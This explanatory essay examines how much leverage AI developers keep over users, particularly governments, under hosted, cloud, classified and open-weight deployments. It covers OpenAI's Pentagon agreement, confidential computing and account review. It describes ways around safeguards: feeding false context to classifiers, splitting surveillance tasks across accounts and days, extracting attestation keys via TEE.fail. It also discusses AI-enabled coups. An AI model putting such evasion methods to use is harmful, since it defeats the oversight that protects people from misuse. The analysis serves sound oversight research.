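# Hosted AI models and released weights: how much leverage a developer keeps over those who use them

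## Weights, hosted access and what leverage means

A company that has built an AI model can let other people use it in two main ways. It can keep the model on servers that it or a cloud partner controls and answer requests over a network, which is how most people use ChatGPT or Claude. Or it can publish the model as a file that anyone may download and run. A company that hosts its model can watch what its customers do, change the model they are using, or stop serving them. Once the file has been published or stolen, the company can do almost none of this to people running their own copies.

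Some developers therefore have leverage over their users that others lack. The strength of that leverage depends on more than where the servers are, and it matters most when the user is a government that relies on AI to carry out its orders.

### What weights are and what it takes to run them

Current general-purpose models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training repeatedly adjusts these weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

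Training a model produces a file of weights. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with producing it, and anyone who has a copy has most of what the developer paid for.

A copy of the weights is useless without a computer that can load them into memory and calculate answers from them, which engineers call inference. The chip maker AMD (2026) worked out the hardware needed for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 has about 2.78 trillion parameters (for present purposes, weights), which fill 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte each. The model uses only some 103 billion of them to process any one token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. But different tokens use different parts of the network, so all the weights have to be in memory at once. AMD spread them over eight data-centre chips with 288 gibibytes of memory each,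 and tested the setup on 1,319 mathematics questions. The weights took up about 191 gibibytes on each chip, and AMD estimated that a single text of a million tokens would raise that to about 205.

An ordinary office computer cannot run such a model, but a ministry with a modest data centre can. AMD's settings allowed at most 64 requests at a time, though, and AMD made no claims about speed, so serving a whole civil service would take many sets of eight chips.

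### How a request reaches a hosted model

The user of a hosted model needs none of this hardware. Anthropic's *API overview*, part of the technical documentation for Claude, describes how a request is handled. (An API is the interface through which one piece of software sends requests to another.) The customer opens an account and gets a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer. The customer's software sends the key and the text of the request to Anthropic's servers, which check the key, run the model on the text and send back the answer. The answer comes with an identifier for the request and another for the organisation to which the key belongs. Anthropic also limits each customer's requests per minute and spending per month.

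By default the interface keeps no memory of a conversation. Anthropic explains that the customer's software instead sends the server the full history with each new message. The response includes the reason the model stopped writing and, if it refused, the category of policy behind the refusal.

Text travels to the server and text travels back. The weights stay where they are. To end a customer's access, the developer need only have its servers reject the key, and nobody has to enter the customer's building or touch its machines. (Some customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and on some of those platforms the cloud company operates the service, which complicates the question of whose hand is on the switch.)

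### Why nobody can take back published weights

A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and users reach the model over a network. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The press often calls such models "open source", but most of their developers withhold the training data and training code, and some attach restrictive licences.

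The division between hosted models and released weights is a simplification. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to the unrestricted release of weights, data and code. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, concedes that a two-way split is reductive but puts the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. Zhang writes that after this point the developer can no longer update its safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down.

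*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer can stop further downloads, with the help of the sites that distribute the file, but "existing copies of the model weights cannot be revoked", and people who have them can pass them on. The developer also doesn't see how people use the copies. They may run the model on their own machines, on rented cloud computers, or through a company that specialises in hosting open models. A cloud company may not know which model its customers are running, but a specialist host will, and it might agree to do some monitoring for the developer.

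Bengio and colleagues note that casual users face a real obstacle when sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face remove a model. A determined user looks for a copy elsewhere or already has one. No recall can reach every copy, because nobody has a list of them. This also makes faults harder to repair. The operator of a hosted model can fix a fault for all its users at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people adopt it.

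A developer that releases a model's weights gives users control it would otherwise keep. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 and promised businesses and institutions "the power to own, customize, and control their AI". A buyer who takes up that offer has a static copy, which runs where the developer cannot reach it and stays the same until somebody changes or replaces it. Theft also produces static copies, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025.

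### Three conditions for leverage

Leverage is a developer's ability to influence what a user does because the user would lose something by defying the developer. It exists between a particular developer and a particular user, and only if the developer can withhold something, the user needs it, and the user believes the developer would really withhold it. Knowing whether a model is hosted or has open weights is therefore not enough to tell how much leverage its developer has.

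A ministry that processes benefit claims with a hosted model might start using the same model to compile lists of protesters. The developer could threaten to withdraw access unless the ministry stops, but any one of three conditions is enough to make that threat ineffective. If the ministry has its own copy of the weights, the developer has nothing to withhold, except perhaps the next version. If the ministry could move to a rival's model over a weekend, losing access would do it little harm. And if the ministry provides half of the developer's income, the minister may reasonably guess that the developer won't carry out the threat.

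A little algebra makes this more exact. Let *L* be the loss that the ministry would suffer from a cut-off, after it has turned to the best substitute available. Let *G* be what it gains from making the lists. Let *p* be the amount by which making the lists raises the chance of a cut-off, in the ministry's own estimation. The threat gives the ministry reason to back down only if

*pL* > *G*.

The inequality shows where a threat can fail, even though ministries don't decide by calculation and none of these quantities has a known value. If either *p* or *L* is zero, their product is zero, and if one is small, the other must be large enough to compensate. The value of *p* also depends on whether the developer would detect a violation. If a developer punishes every violation it discovers but discovers only one in ten, *p* is at most 0.1. Finally, *p* is the difference between the chance of losing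 the service after a violation and the chance of losing it without one. A ministry that expects to lose the service whatever it does gains nothing by obeying, so the threat has no force even though the cut-off is certain.

*G* matters just as much, and people tend to forget it. A developer's threat that would stop a ministry from committing some convenient abuse may have no influence on a ruler who expects to lose office or go to prison by complying, even if the supplier, contract and servers are the same.

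A developer's willingness to stop a particular use of its model is separate from its ability to do so. The publisher of an open-weight model may sincerely want to prevent surveillance and may ban it in the licence, but as Kapoor and colleagues point out, such restrictions are hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore. Its published principles therefore don't show that it can prevent that use. The operator of a hosted model can "in theory" restrict or block access, in the words of the same paper, but its control of the servers doesn't show that it will, because contracts, revenue, the opinions of staff and the law can all affect that decision.

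When a developer actually cuts off a user, its leverage has usually failed, because the user defied the threat. The cut-off may still hamper the user until it finds a substitute. Denying the user a tool in this way can be worthwhile, but it is different from changing the user's mind.

### Why this matters for rulers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators rely on others, since an army needs soldiers, a government needs civil servants and an economy needs workers. It describes people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history, and warns that AI could remove that check. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could have them built to obey one person, and would no longer need to persuade anyone. AI would not have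 to replace everyone, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda on the American presidency, lists several reasons officials refuse to break the law. The law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse, a later administration may prosecute them if they go along, and they have political, moral and social commitments of their own. An AI system can't lose a job or go to prison, and LawAI sees no reason to expect that any of these considerations will influence AI systems by default.

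Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that there will be pressure to do so, and they do not expect slavish loyalty by default. But they doubt that the pressure will be enough, because leaders have an interest in obedient systems, emergencies shorten the time for scrutiny, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is. Their argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, which they described in April 2025 as far beyond the systems of the day. AI is closer to doing office work than soldiering, though, and they argue that loyal AI in government departments could strengthen surveillance, censorship and propaganda even if the army stayed human.

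A ruler who replaces ten thousand officials with a hosted AI model no longer depends on the officials, but does depend on the supplier, who controls the weights and the servers they run on. Forethought's list of safeguards includes terms of service that the supplier enforces by technical means, reasoning that a leader cannot remove them alone. That is plausible for a hosted model, but a ruler who holds a static copy of the weights depends on neither the officials nor the supplier.

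A company is probably not an adequate substitute for ten thousand officials. Officials see the orders they receive, and each can refuse for their own reasons, so a ruler has to win over or frighten a great many of them. With a company, the ruler only has to win over or frighten the few executives who decide whether it complies. A company's advantage is that it can stop everything in an afternoon. But nobody elected the executives either, and Forethought counts the heads of leading AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

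Partly for that reason, Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If the providers are interchangeable, no single company can coerce the state. But this also means that the companies can restrain a lawless ruler only if they all refuse to cooperate.

### Six questions for judging a case

One can judge how much leverage a developer has over a given user by asking six questions. Their order matters because an early answer can make some later questions pointless.

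1. **Who holds the weights?** If the user has a copy that the developer cannot reach, most of what the developer could withhold is already gone.
2. **What can the developer see and stop?** It cannot punish a use that it never notices, and it may notice a use that its contract or its technical position does not let it stop.
3. **What can it change?** Short of a cut-off, a developer may be able to alter a model's behaviour, retire a version or hold back the next one.
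4. **What survives a release or a leak?** Even a developer that has lost control of the copies may keep something that users want, such as updates or support.
5. **What would replacement cost?** This is the *L* of the inequality: the money, time and lost performance involved in moving to the best substitute. It depends on the task and on how long the user can wait.
6. **Who can give the developer orders?** A state may be able to compel a company to keep serving a user or to stop, and the state may itself be the user. In that case the developer's control of the servers gives the government one more thing to command.

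## Who holds the weights and who runs the servers

The split between hosted models and released weights leaves out several arrangements that matter to governments. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight components, including the computing hardware, the weights, and operational control and records. They point out that parties with competing interests control different components.

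Their article is about how open AI should be, but the division is equally useful for judging leverage. A developer can have full legal ownership of a model and still have to ask Amazon to switch it off. For any deployment, one needs to know who can log in to the machines, who sees the requests, who can stop the service and who can replace the model.

### Five arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model on machines that its own engineers operate. They can log in, read requests (within any limits the company has promised its customers), reject a customer's key and quickly replace the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that such a developer can look for unusual activity and investigate abuse.

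Sometimes a commercial cloud company runs the servers. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to many developers' models through Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS sets up a dedicated account for each developer's models inside its own cloud, and that the developer cannot enter that account. Amazon therefore runs the model, receives the requests and can shut off access. Amazon's employees don't ordinarily read the requests. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" security design, with exceptions for particular models, in which software checks for breaches of Amazon's terms and of the developers' own policies.

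How much the developer sees now varies from model to model. For some models, AWS keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days and does not share them with the developer. But Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. AWS also has a setting that lets Bedrock pass customers' data to the developer, and customers must accept it to use certain models. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, stressed that the new requirement was Anthropic's policy, not Amazon's decision. It also reported security researcher Chris Farris's complaint that AWS had broken Bedrock's core promise to its customers. A developer that has handed over the running of its model can evidently regain some visibility if its best models are attractive enough for the cloud company and customers to accept the condition.

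A cloud partner can also allow uses that the developer's own terms forbid. In 2023 OpenAI's terms forbade military use of its models, but Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology. TechRadar reports that the Pentagon accessed the models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, to which the same policies did not apply.

Cloud companies also build separate data centres for governments. Those used for secret work are on networks with no connection to the public internet, and the people who run them need security clearances. Claude became available on classified military systems through AWS and the data-analysis company Palantir, according to Reuters. The cloud company or the government administers the machines, but the developer may still have filters, monitoring software or its own cleared staff inside. The developer can see and do only what those programs and people can, and only for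 as long as the government allows them in.

If the developer has no people or software inside the government's network, the government has a static copy of the model. Administrators who work for the agency or its contractor log in, see the requests, and turn the model on and off. They also decide whether to install new versions the developer delivers. The developer may still have a contract and send invoices, but it learns what the model is doing only if somebody tells it.

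With published weights, every user is in the position of that agency, and a government need not deal with the developer at all, though it might still buy help. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks, including Reflection, which the German broadcaster DW describes as a startup making open-source AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would get anything from Reflection that it could not download, since the company had yet to release a model two months later.

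### Which levers each arrangement leaves

The table shows what the developer can do under each arrangement. "Yes" means the developer can do it under normal circumstances without anyone's help or permission.

| Arrangement | Usage review | Blocking | Cut-off | Update | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial cloud partner | Some models | Shared | Through partner | Through partner | Through partner |
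| Government cloud with developer's safeguards | Cleared staff only | Depends on contract | Uncertain | With permission | Uncertain |
| Static copy in a closed government network | No | Built-in only | No | If installed | No |
| Published weights | No | Built-in only | No | If adopted | No |

When a model runs on a commercial cloud, the developer can review usage only for the models whose data the cloud partner shares. Both companies help block requests, the developer by training the model to refuse some and the partner by running its own detection software. The developer must go through the partner to cut off access, update the model or retire it, because it cannot enter the account where the model runs. The partner will usually cooperate because it wants the next model. But it also has its own customers and government contracts, and the developer may not be able to rely on its cooperation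 if the user is a government that also buys billions of dollars of cloud services.

In a government cloud, only staff with clearances can review requests, and the government decides who gets a clearance. New software, including updates, normally needs the network owner's security approval. The entries for cut-off and retirement are uncertain because they depend on who has administrator rights on the machines and what the contract lets them do.

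A developer's ability to block uses of its model in a government cloud depends on its contract, and two companies on the same kind of network can agree to very different terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. According to 9to5Google, Google also has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Even if Google runs its own filters, they restrain the government very little if it can have them loosened on request.

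Blocking is "built-in only" for static copies and published weights. The model will refuse some requests because it was trained to, but whoever holds the weights can train it further until it stops refusing, and can remove any separate filter that came with it. Updates reach a static copy only if the agency installs them, and reach copies of published weights only if each user adopts them.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

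The best-documented case of a government cloud with the developer's safeguards is OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In July 2025 the department signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 it wanted to put the companies' models on classified networks. Talks with Anthropic broke down over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on 27 February OpenAI reached a deal.

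OpenAI published its account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the next day. The company rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. To enforce these limits, OpenAI keeps the models in the cloud and off "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. It also runs and updates the safeguards around them, including classifiers, which are separate programs that score requests or answers for forbidden content and may block them. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the department, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

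In principle, hosting the model gives OpenAI much more control than a company has over a static copy. It could see violations, block them and stop serving the model, and it would not have to rely on the department's account of what its analysts were doing.

The published text supports only part of this. The contract language OpenAI quotes covers what the department may do with the system. OpenAI lists cloud-only deployment, classifiers and cleared staff as parts of the agreement, but it quotes no clause that secures them. It also quotes no termination clause. It says it could terminate after a violation "as with any contract", which leaves open how much notice it must give, who decides whether a violation has occurred, and whether the service keeps running during a dispute.

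The quoted clauses are also looser than the three prohibitions. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", and the clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The quoted text gives a date for one Pentagon directive in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. OpenAI may have addressed this elsewhere in the contract, but the quoted text doesn't confirm that later changes are excluded.

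Some of the safeguards were unfinished when OpenAI announced them. On 2 March the company added language against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to the change but had not formally signed it. Two days later, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, OpenAI's head of national security policy said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", and the technical mechanisms were to be settled during a three-month implementation period.

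OpenAI doesn't say who operates the servers. "Cloud-only" rules out a copy on a drone, but a cloud on a classified network still runs on physical machines that somebody guards. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted at the time of the February deal that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. On 17 March OpenAI signed a contract to sell its models to defence agencies through Amazon for classified and unclassified work, and Reuters reported that this would enable it to support the Pentagon under the February deal. Amazon therefore probably operates at least some of the machines. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that an earlier OpenAI product for agencies can run in Microsoft's government cloud, so Microsoft is another possible host.

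Who operates the system matters in a dispute. Suppose a classifier flags analysts who are feeding the model location records of American protesters. The alert has to reach a cleared OpenAI employee, who then has to explain a classified operation to the executives who decide about the contract, some of whom may have no clearance. If they decide to stop the service, someone with an administrator's account has to shut it off, and that person may work for Amazon. Meanwhile, the government can cancel the employee's clearance, refuse entry to the building or close the connection OpenAI uses to send updates. It could perhaps do all this while the model kept answering requests. OpenAI's promise to run the safeguards does not settle what would happen to them if the government locked OpenAI out.

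The contract might answer some of these questions. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The OpenAI amendment dated 27 February confirms that the company will embed engineers with the military, and it allows them to go as far forward as combatant commands. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet produced their contracts for classified networks.

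Another document in the same release, a version of the contract numbered P00003, led to a dispute about the model itself. It required OpenAI to deliver "Mission Models", defined as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed to reporters that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon now says that none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase. The 27 February version keeps the heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text below it.

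OpenAI's denial may well be true, and the Pentagon supports it, but the episode still shows what the department wanted at some point in the negotiations. It also matters for judging the safeguards, because if a model rarely refuses, the classifiers have to do most of the blocking.

### Is it safety theatre?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attacked the deal in a memo to employees that leaked in early March. He wrote that in military applications, safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". According to The Decoder, he argued mostly that a model lacks information about how it is being used. A model analysing a set of records cannot determine whether the people in them are Americans, whether the government bought the data from a broker, or whether a person will check its answer before somebody fires a missile. Users can also often get round a refusal by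 giving the model false information about the data.

Amodei was hardly neutral, since his company had just lost the business to OpenAI, and the 20% figure is an unmeasured impression. He later apologised for the memo, according to Fortune (2026). But the technical argument doesn't depend on his motives, and it seems to me largely right about classifiers that receive only the text of a request. A request to find every person who visited two addresses on the same day looks the same whether the addresses are in Tehran or are falsely labelled as being there.

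OpenAI says that other AI companies have reduced or removed their models' guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. A usage policy is a promise by the customer, and a developer that cannot see the requests cannot independently check whether the customer keeps it. OpenAI argues that the several imperfect layers in its own design protect better than one promise. Its engineers may also know things that no classifier can infer from a request, such as which office is asking and what it does with the answers.

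This reply also counts against Anthropic's position. Anthropic wanted a contractual ban on certain uses, but Amodei's doubts about detection apply to Anthropic's contracts as much as to OpenAI's. A clear ban and a way to detect violations each do little without the other. On the published evidence, Anthropic held out for the stronger ban, while OpenAI claims to have the better means of detection.

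OpenAI is less convincing when it says that cloud-only deployment makes fully autonomous weapons impossible because they would need a model on the device. That is a fair point about a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon with a working link could take instructions from a model in a data centre. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that cloud networks could run automated decision-making systems, although they also make those systems easier to control or cut off.

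### Locking a copy on the customer's premises

A developer that has to put its weights on somebody else's machines can try to prevent copying. Ordinary encryption helps only a little, because it protects the weights only while they are on disk. The computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator can then normally copy them from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the machine's own administrators cannot read. The developer then needs proof, called attestation, that the customer's machine has such an area and is running the approved software.

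1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the file to the customer and keeps the key.
2. When the customer's machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
4. If both are correct, the server sends the key into the protected memory, where the chip decrypts the weights and runs the model.

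If the approved software includes the developer's classifiers, the customer cannot remove them without changing the fingerprint and losing the key. The developer can also issue keys that expire, which lets it cut off service on a machine it has never touched. If a key lasts 90 days and the developer refuses to renew it, the customer has between 0 and 90 days of service left, or 45 on average if the dispute starts at a random time. Shorter keys make the threat stronger because they give the customer less time to find a substitute.

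Nvidia has sold data-centre chips with confidential computing since the H100 generation, and since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on hardware in customers' own buildings, including on networks with no outside connection. Expiring keys are hardest to use on a closed network because the machine cannot contact the developer's key server. Either someone has to carry new keys in, or the key server has to be inside the network, where the customer guards it.

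Physical possession is the other weakness. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, including some of the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can forge the proof that the developer relies on. The chip makers consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection, but a government that runs its own data centre has physical access every day. Hardware locks probably suffice against a commercial customer that fears a lawsuit, but they only delay a determined state.

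A military might also refuse to accept expiring keys. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, vowed that American troops would never be "held hostage" by technology companies, Bloomberg Government reported. An expiring key would create the kind of dependence he objected to. OpenAI's published account of its agreement mentions no such key.

### What an assessor should ask for

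In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the eight agreements for classified networks. She asked for the full terms of each contract and any changes proposed during the negotiations. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms were still the same as in February. Her letter is a good model for an assessor, because it asks for the wording itself and allows for the possibility that the wording has changed. The contract alone won't show who controls the machines, however, so an assessor needs some further documents:

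- The signed contract with every amendment, and written confirmation from both sides of which version is in force. The dispute over P00003 shows why one side's copy is not enough.
- The agreement between the developer and the cloud company. This should establish whether the cloud company must carry out a cut-off that the developer asks for, how quickly, and whether the government can tell it not to.
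- A list of every place that holds a complete copy of the weights, backups included, with the names of the organisations that can decrypt each one.
- A list of the administrator accounts on those machines, showing who employs each holder and who can take the account away.
- The data-retention settings in use, and the names of those who receive the stored requests. On a closed network, the assessor should also ask whether an alert can reach anyone at the developer who has the authority to act on it.
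- The log of changes to the model and its classifiers. If OpenAI says that it updates its classifiers, there should be dates on which it did so, and a record of who approved each change.
- The results of a rehearsed cut-off, including the time from the developer's decision to the model's last answer. If nobody has ever tried one, the assessor should treat the cut-off as unproven, whatever the contract provides.

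## Reviewing use and cutting off accounts

Before a developer can punish a forbidden use of its model, it has to know who the customer is, keep a record of the requests, pick out the suspicious ones and have a person review them. It can then warn the customer, slow the service down, suspend the account or close it permanently. Companies skip or reorder steps, but if one of the first four fails, the others usually don't happen.

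This keeps *p* low in the inequality *pL* > *G*. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of knowing which ministry is behind an account, an 80% chance of still having the relevant records, a 50% chance that its software flags them, a 70% chance that a reviewer recognises the violation, and a 50% chance that the executives then act. (Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.) The chance that all five steps succeed is the product of these figures, about 13%, even though each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail. The figures are invented, but any long chain of uncertain steps has this weakness.

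### Knowing who the customer is

A ministry identifies itself when it signs a contract, but many other customers sign up on a website, and the developer has to rely on telephone numbers, payment cards and billing addresses to identify them. Qian (2026) reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Anthropic also began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026.

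Intermediaries can defeat all these checks. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but many Chinese developers buy access from "transfer stations", businesses that forward requests through their own accounts. Anthropic sees the reseller's account and network address, not the customer's. The price can be as low as a tenth of the official one. According to Qian, different businesses obtain the accounts, run the servers and sell to the public, so when Anthropic bans an account, a replacement can be running within hours. This lowers both *p* and *L*, because the developer probably won't trace the buyer, and the buyer loses only an afternoon's work if the reseller's account is closed.

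A government department would get less out of this market than a student or a programmer does. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center audited 17 resellers and found that many secretly substituted other models. On a medical test, access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, while Google's official service scored about 84%. The reseller's server also receives the full text of every request. A ministry could not sensibly process benefit claims this way, although a small intelligence unit with a few hundred questions might take the risk.

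Lawful intermediaries also come between developers and users. Cursor, a coding tool, buys model output from several AI companies and resells it to programmers. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company typically relies on custom contracts to make sure large partners comply with its terms. But OpenAI may not know who those partners' customers are. If a ministry uses a model through a contractor's software, the developer may be unable to tell the ministry's requests from the rest of the contractor's traffic.

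### Keeping records long enough to see a pattern

Many business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the developer deletes requests and answers once the model has replied. Software can still check each exchange as it happens. Even under these contracts, Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results and can hold flagged content for up to two years. Review under these contracts is weak when a task contains no obviously forbidden request.

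The ministry in the earlier example could compile its list of protesters in four requests. It would ask the model to tidy a table of phone locations, then find the phones that were near a certain square on three dates, match those phones to names in a register, and sort the names by employer. Police searching for a missing person or a shop studying its customers might make any one of these requests. Only someone who sees all four together will recognize what the ministry is doing, and the ministry can make that harder by sending the requests from different accounts on different days.

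Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justifies keeping data on the grounds that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it isn't enough. Records also help detect the use of stolen passwords, since a thief using a bank's account looks like the bank until the pattern of requests changes.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it therefore required customers to let it keep all requests and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that the rule overrode their zero-retention agreements. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, but customers had other worries. One programmer, commenting under lebovic's post *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, pointed out that "all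 traffic" from a coding agent is basically the entire codebase. Banks, law firms and drug companies have strict rules about who may see certain records. Many businesses would also have had to notify their own customers and amend contracts before another company could store their data.

Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement within three months. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) attributed the change to pushback from businesses and noted that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. Anthropic says eligible customers can now use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications until a permanent replacement is ready. According to its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, other customers must still accept 30-day retention unless the company expressly authorises an exception.

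The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to see the traffic or the flags.

This suits a bank that fears stolen passwords, because the bank and Anthropic both want to catch the thief. It is much less useful when the customer is the offender. If the ministry compiles its list on the minister's orders, the flag goes to the ministry. Anthropic's examples of what the software looks for are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, not surveillance. Anthropic doesn't say whether it could suspend a customer that ignored the flags. A banking group that helped with the design mentions agreed conditions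 under which a person may look at the data. Anyone judging Anthropic's leverage over a government would need to read the equivalent conditions in that government's contract.

The episode gives a rough idea of how hard it is to get customers to accept visibility into their use. Anthropic had one of the best models in the world and still couldn't hold its customers to the rule for a whole summer. A government with secrecy laws would have even more reason than a bank to refuse.

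### Scores and reviewers

The developer decides how high a classifier's score must be before it blocks an exchange or sends it to a reviewer. Because forbidden requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden. A classifier that catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand will produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 mistaken ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The developer can require a higher score, but then it misses more of the forbidden requests. It can also look for accounts that collect many flags, which again requires records.

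The reviewers need to know the language and the subject, and they need permission to read the text. Even then they may see nothing wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. A classifier trained to recognise propaganda might well fail to flag a memo about last month's results, though in this case the memos described the campaign, which presumably helped the investigators. A supplier may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that hostile groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

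### Warning, throttling and suspending

The mildest response to a confirmed violation is a warning. It works only if it reaches someone who can stop the violation and who believes a harsher penalty will follow if it continues. A warning also alerts the user that the developer is watching. An honest customer with one reckless employee will be grateful for it, but a dishonest customer can use the time to split its tasks more finely or move its data elsewhere.

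Throttling means lowering the number of requests an account may make in a given period. Developers already set such limits for commercial reasons, so they need no new systems. Throttling works against uses that need many requests, such as reading a whole country's emails. It does little against uses that need only a few. A limit of one request a minute still allows 1,440 a day, and the ministry needed four. A user with several accounts can also divide the work among them.

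Suspension stops the service but keeps the account, so the developer can restore access once the customer has explained its use or changed it. Because proof may take months, the developer needs a clause that lets it suspend on suspicion. It will therefore sometimes suspend an innocent customer, and if that customer is a hospital, the developer may be more afraid of making a mistake than the hospital is of being suspended. Termination is permanent, so it needs stronger grounds in the contract.

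### Four decisions to cut off a user

Suppliers say little in public about customers they have warned or throttled. The best evidence comes from cases where they announced they were ending a service.

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025). Seven weeks earlier The Guardian had reported that the military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, obtained through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company's terms forbid such surveillance. But Microsoft also promises customers that it won't open their files in this kind of investigation, and Smith wrote that it never looked at the ministry's content. Instead, it examined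 its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

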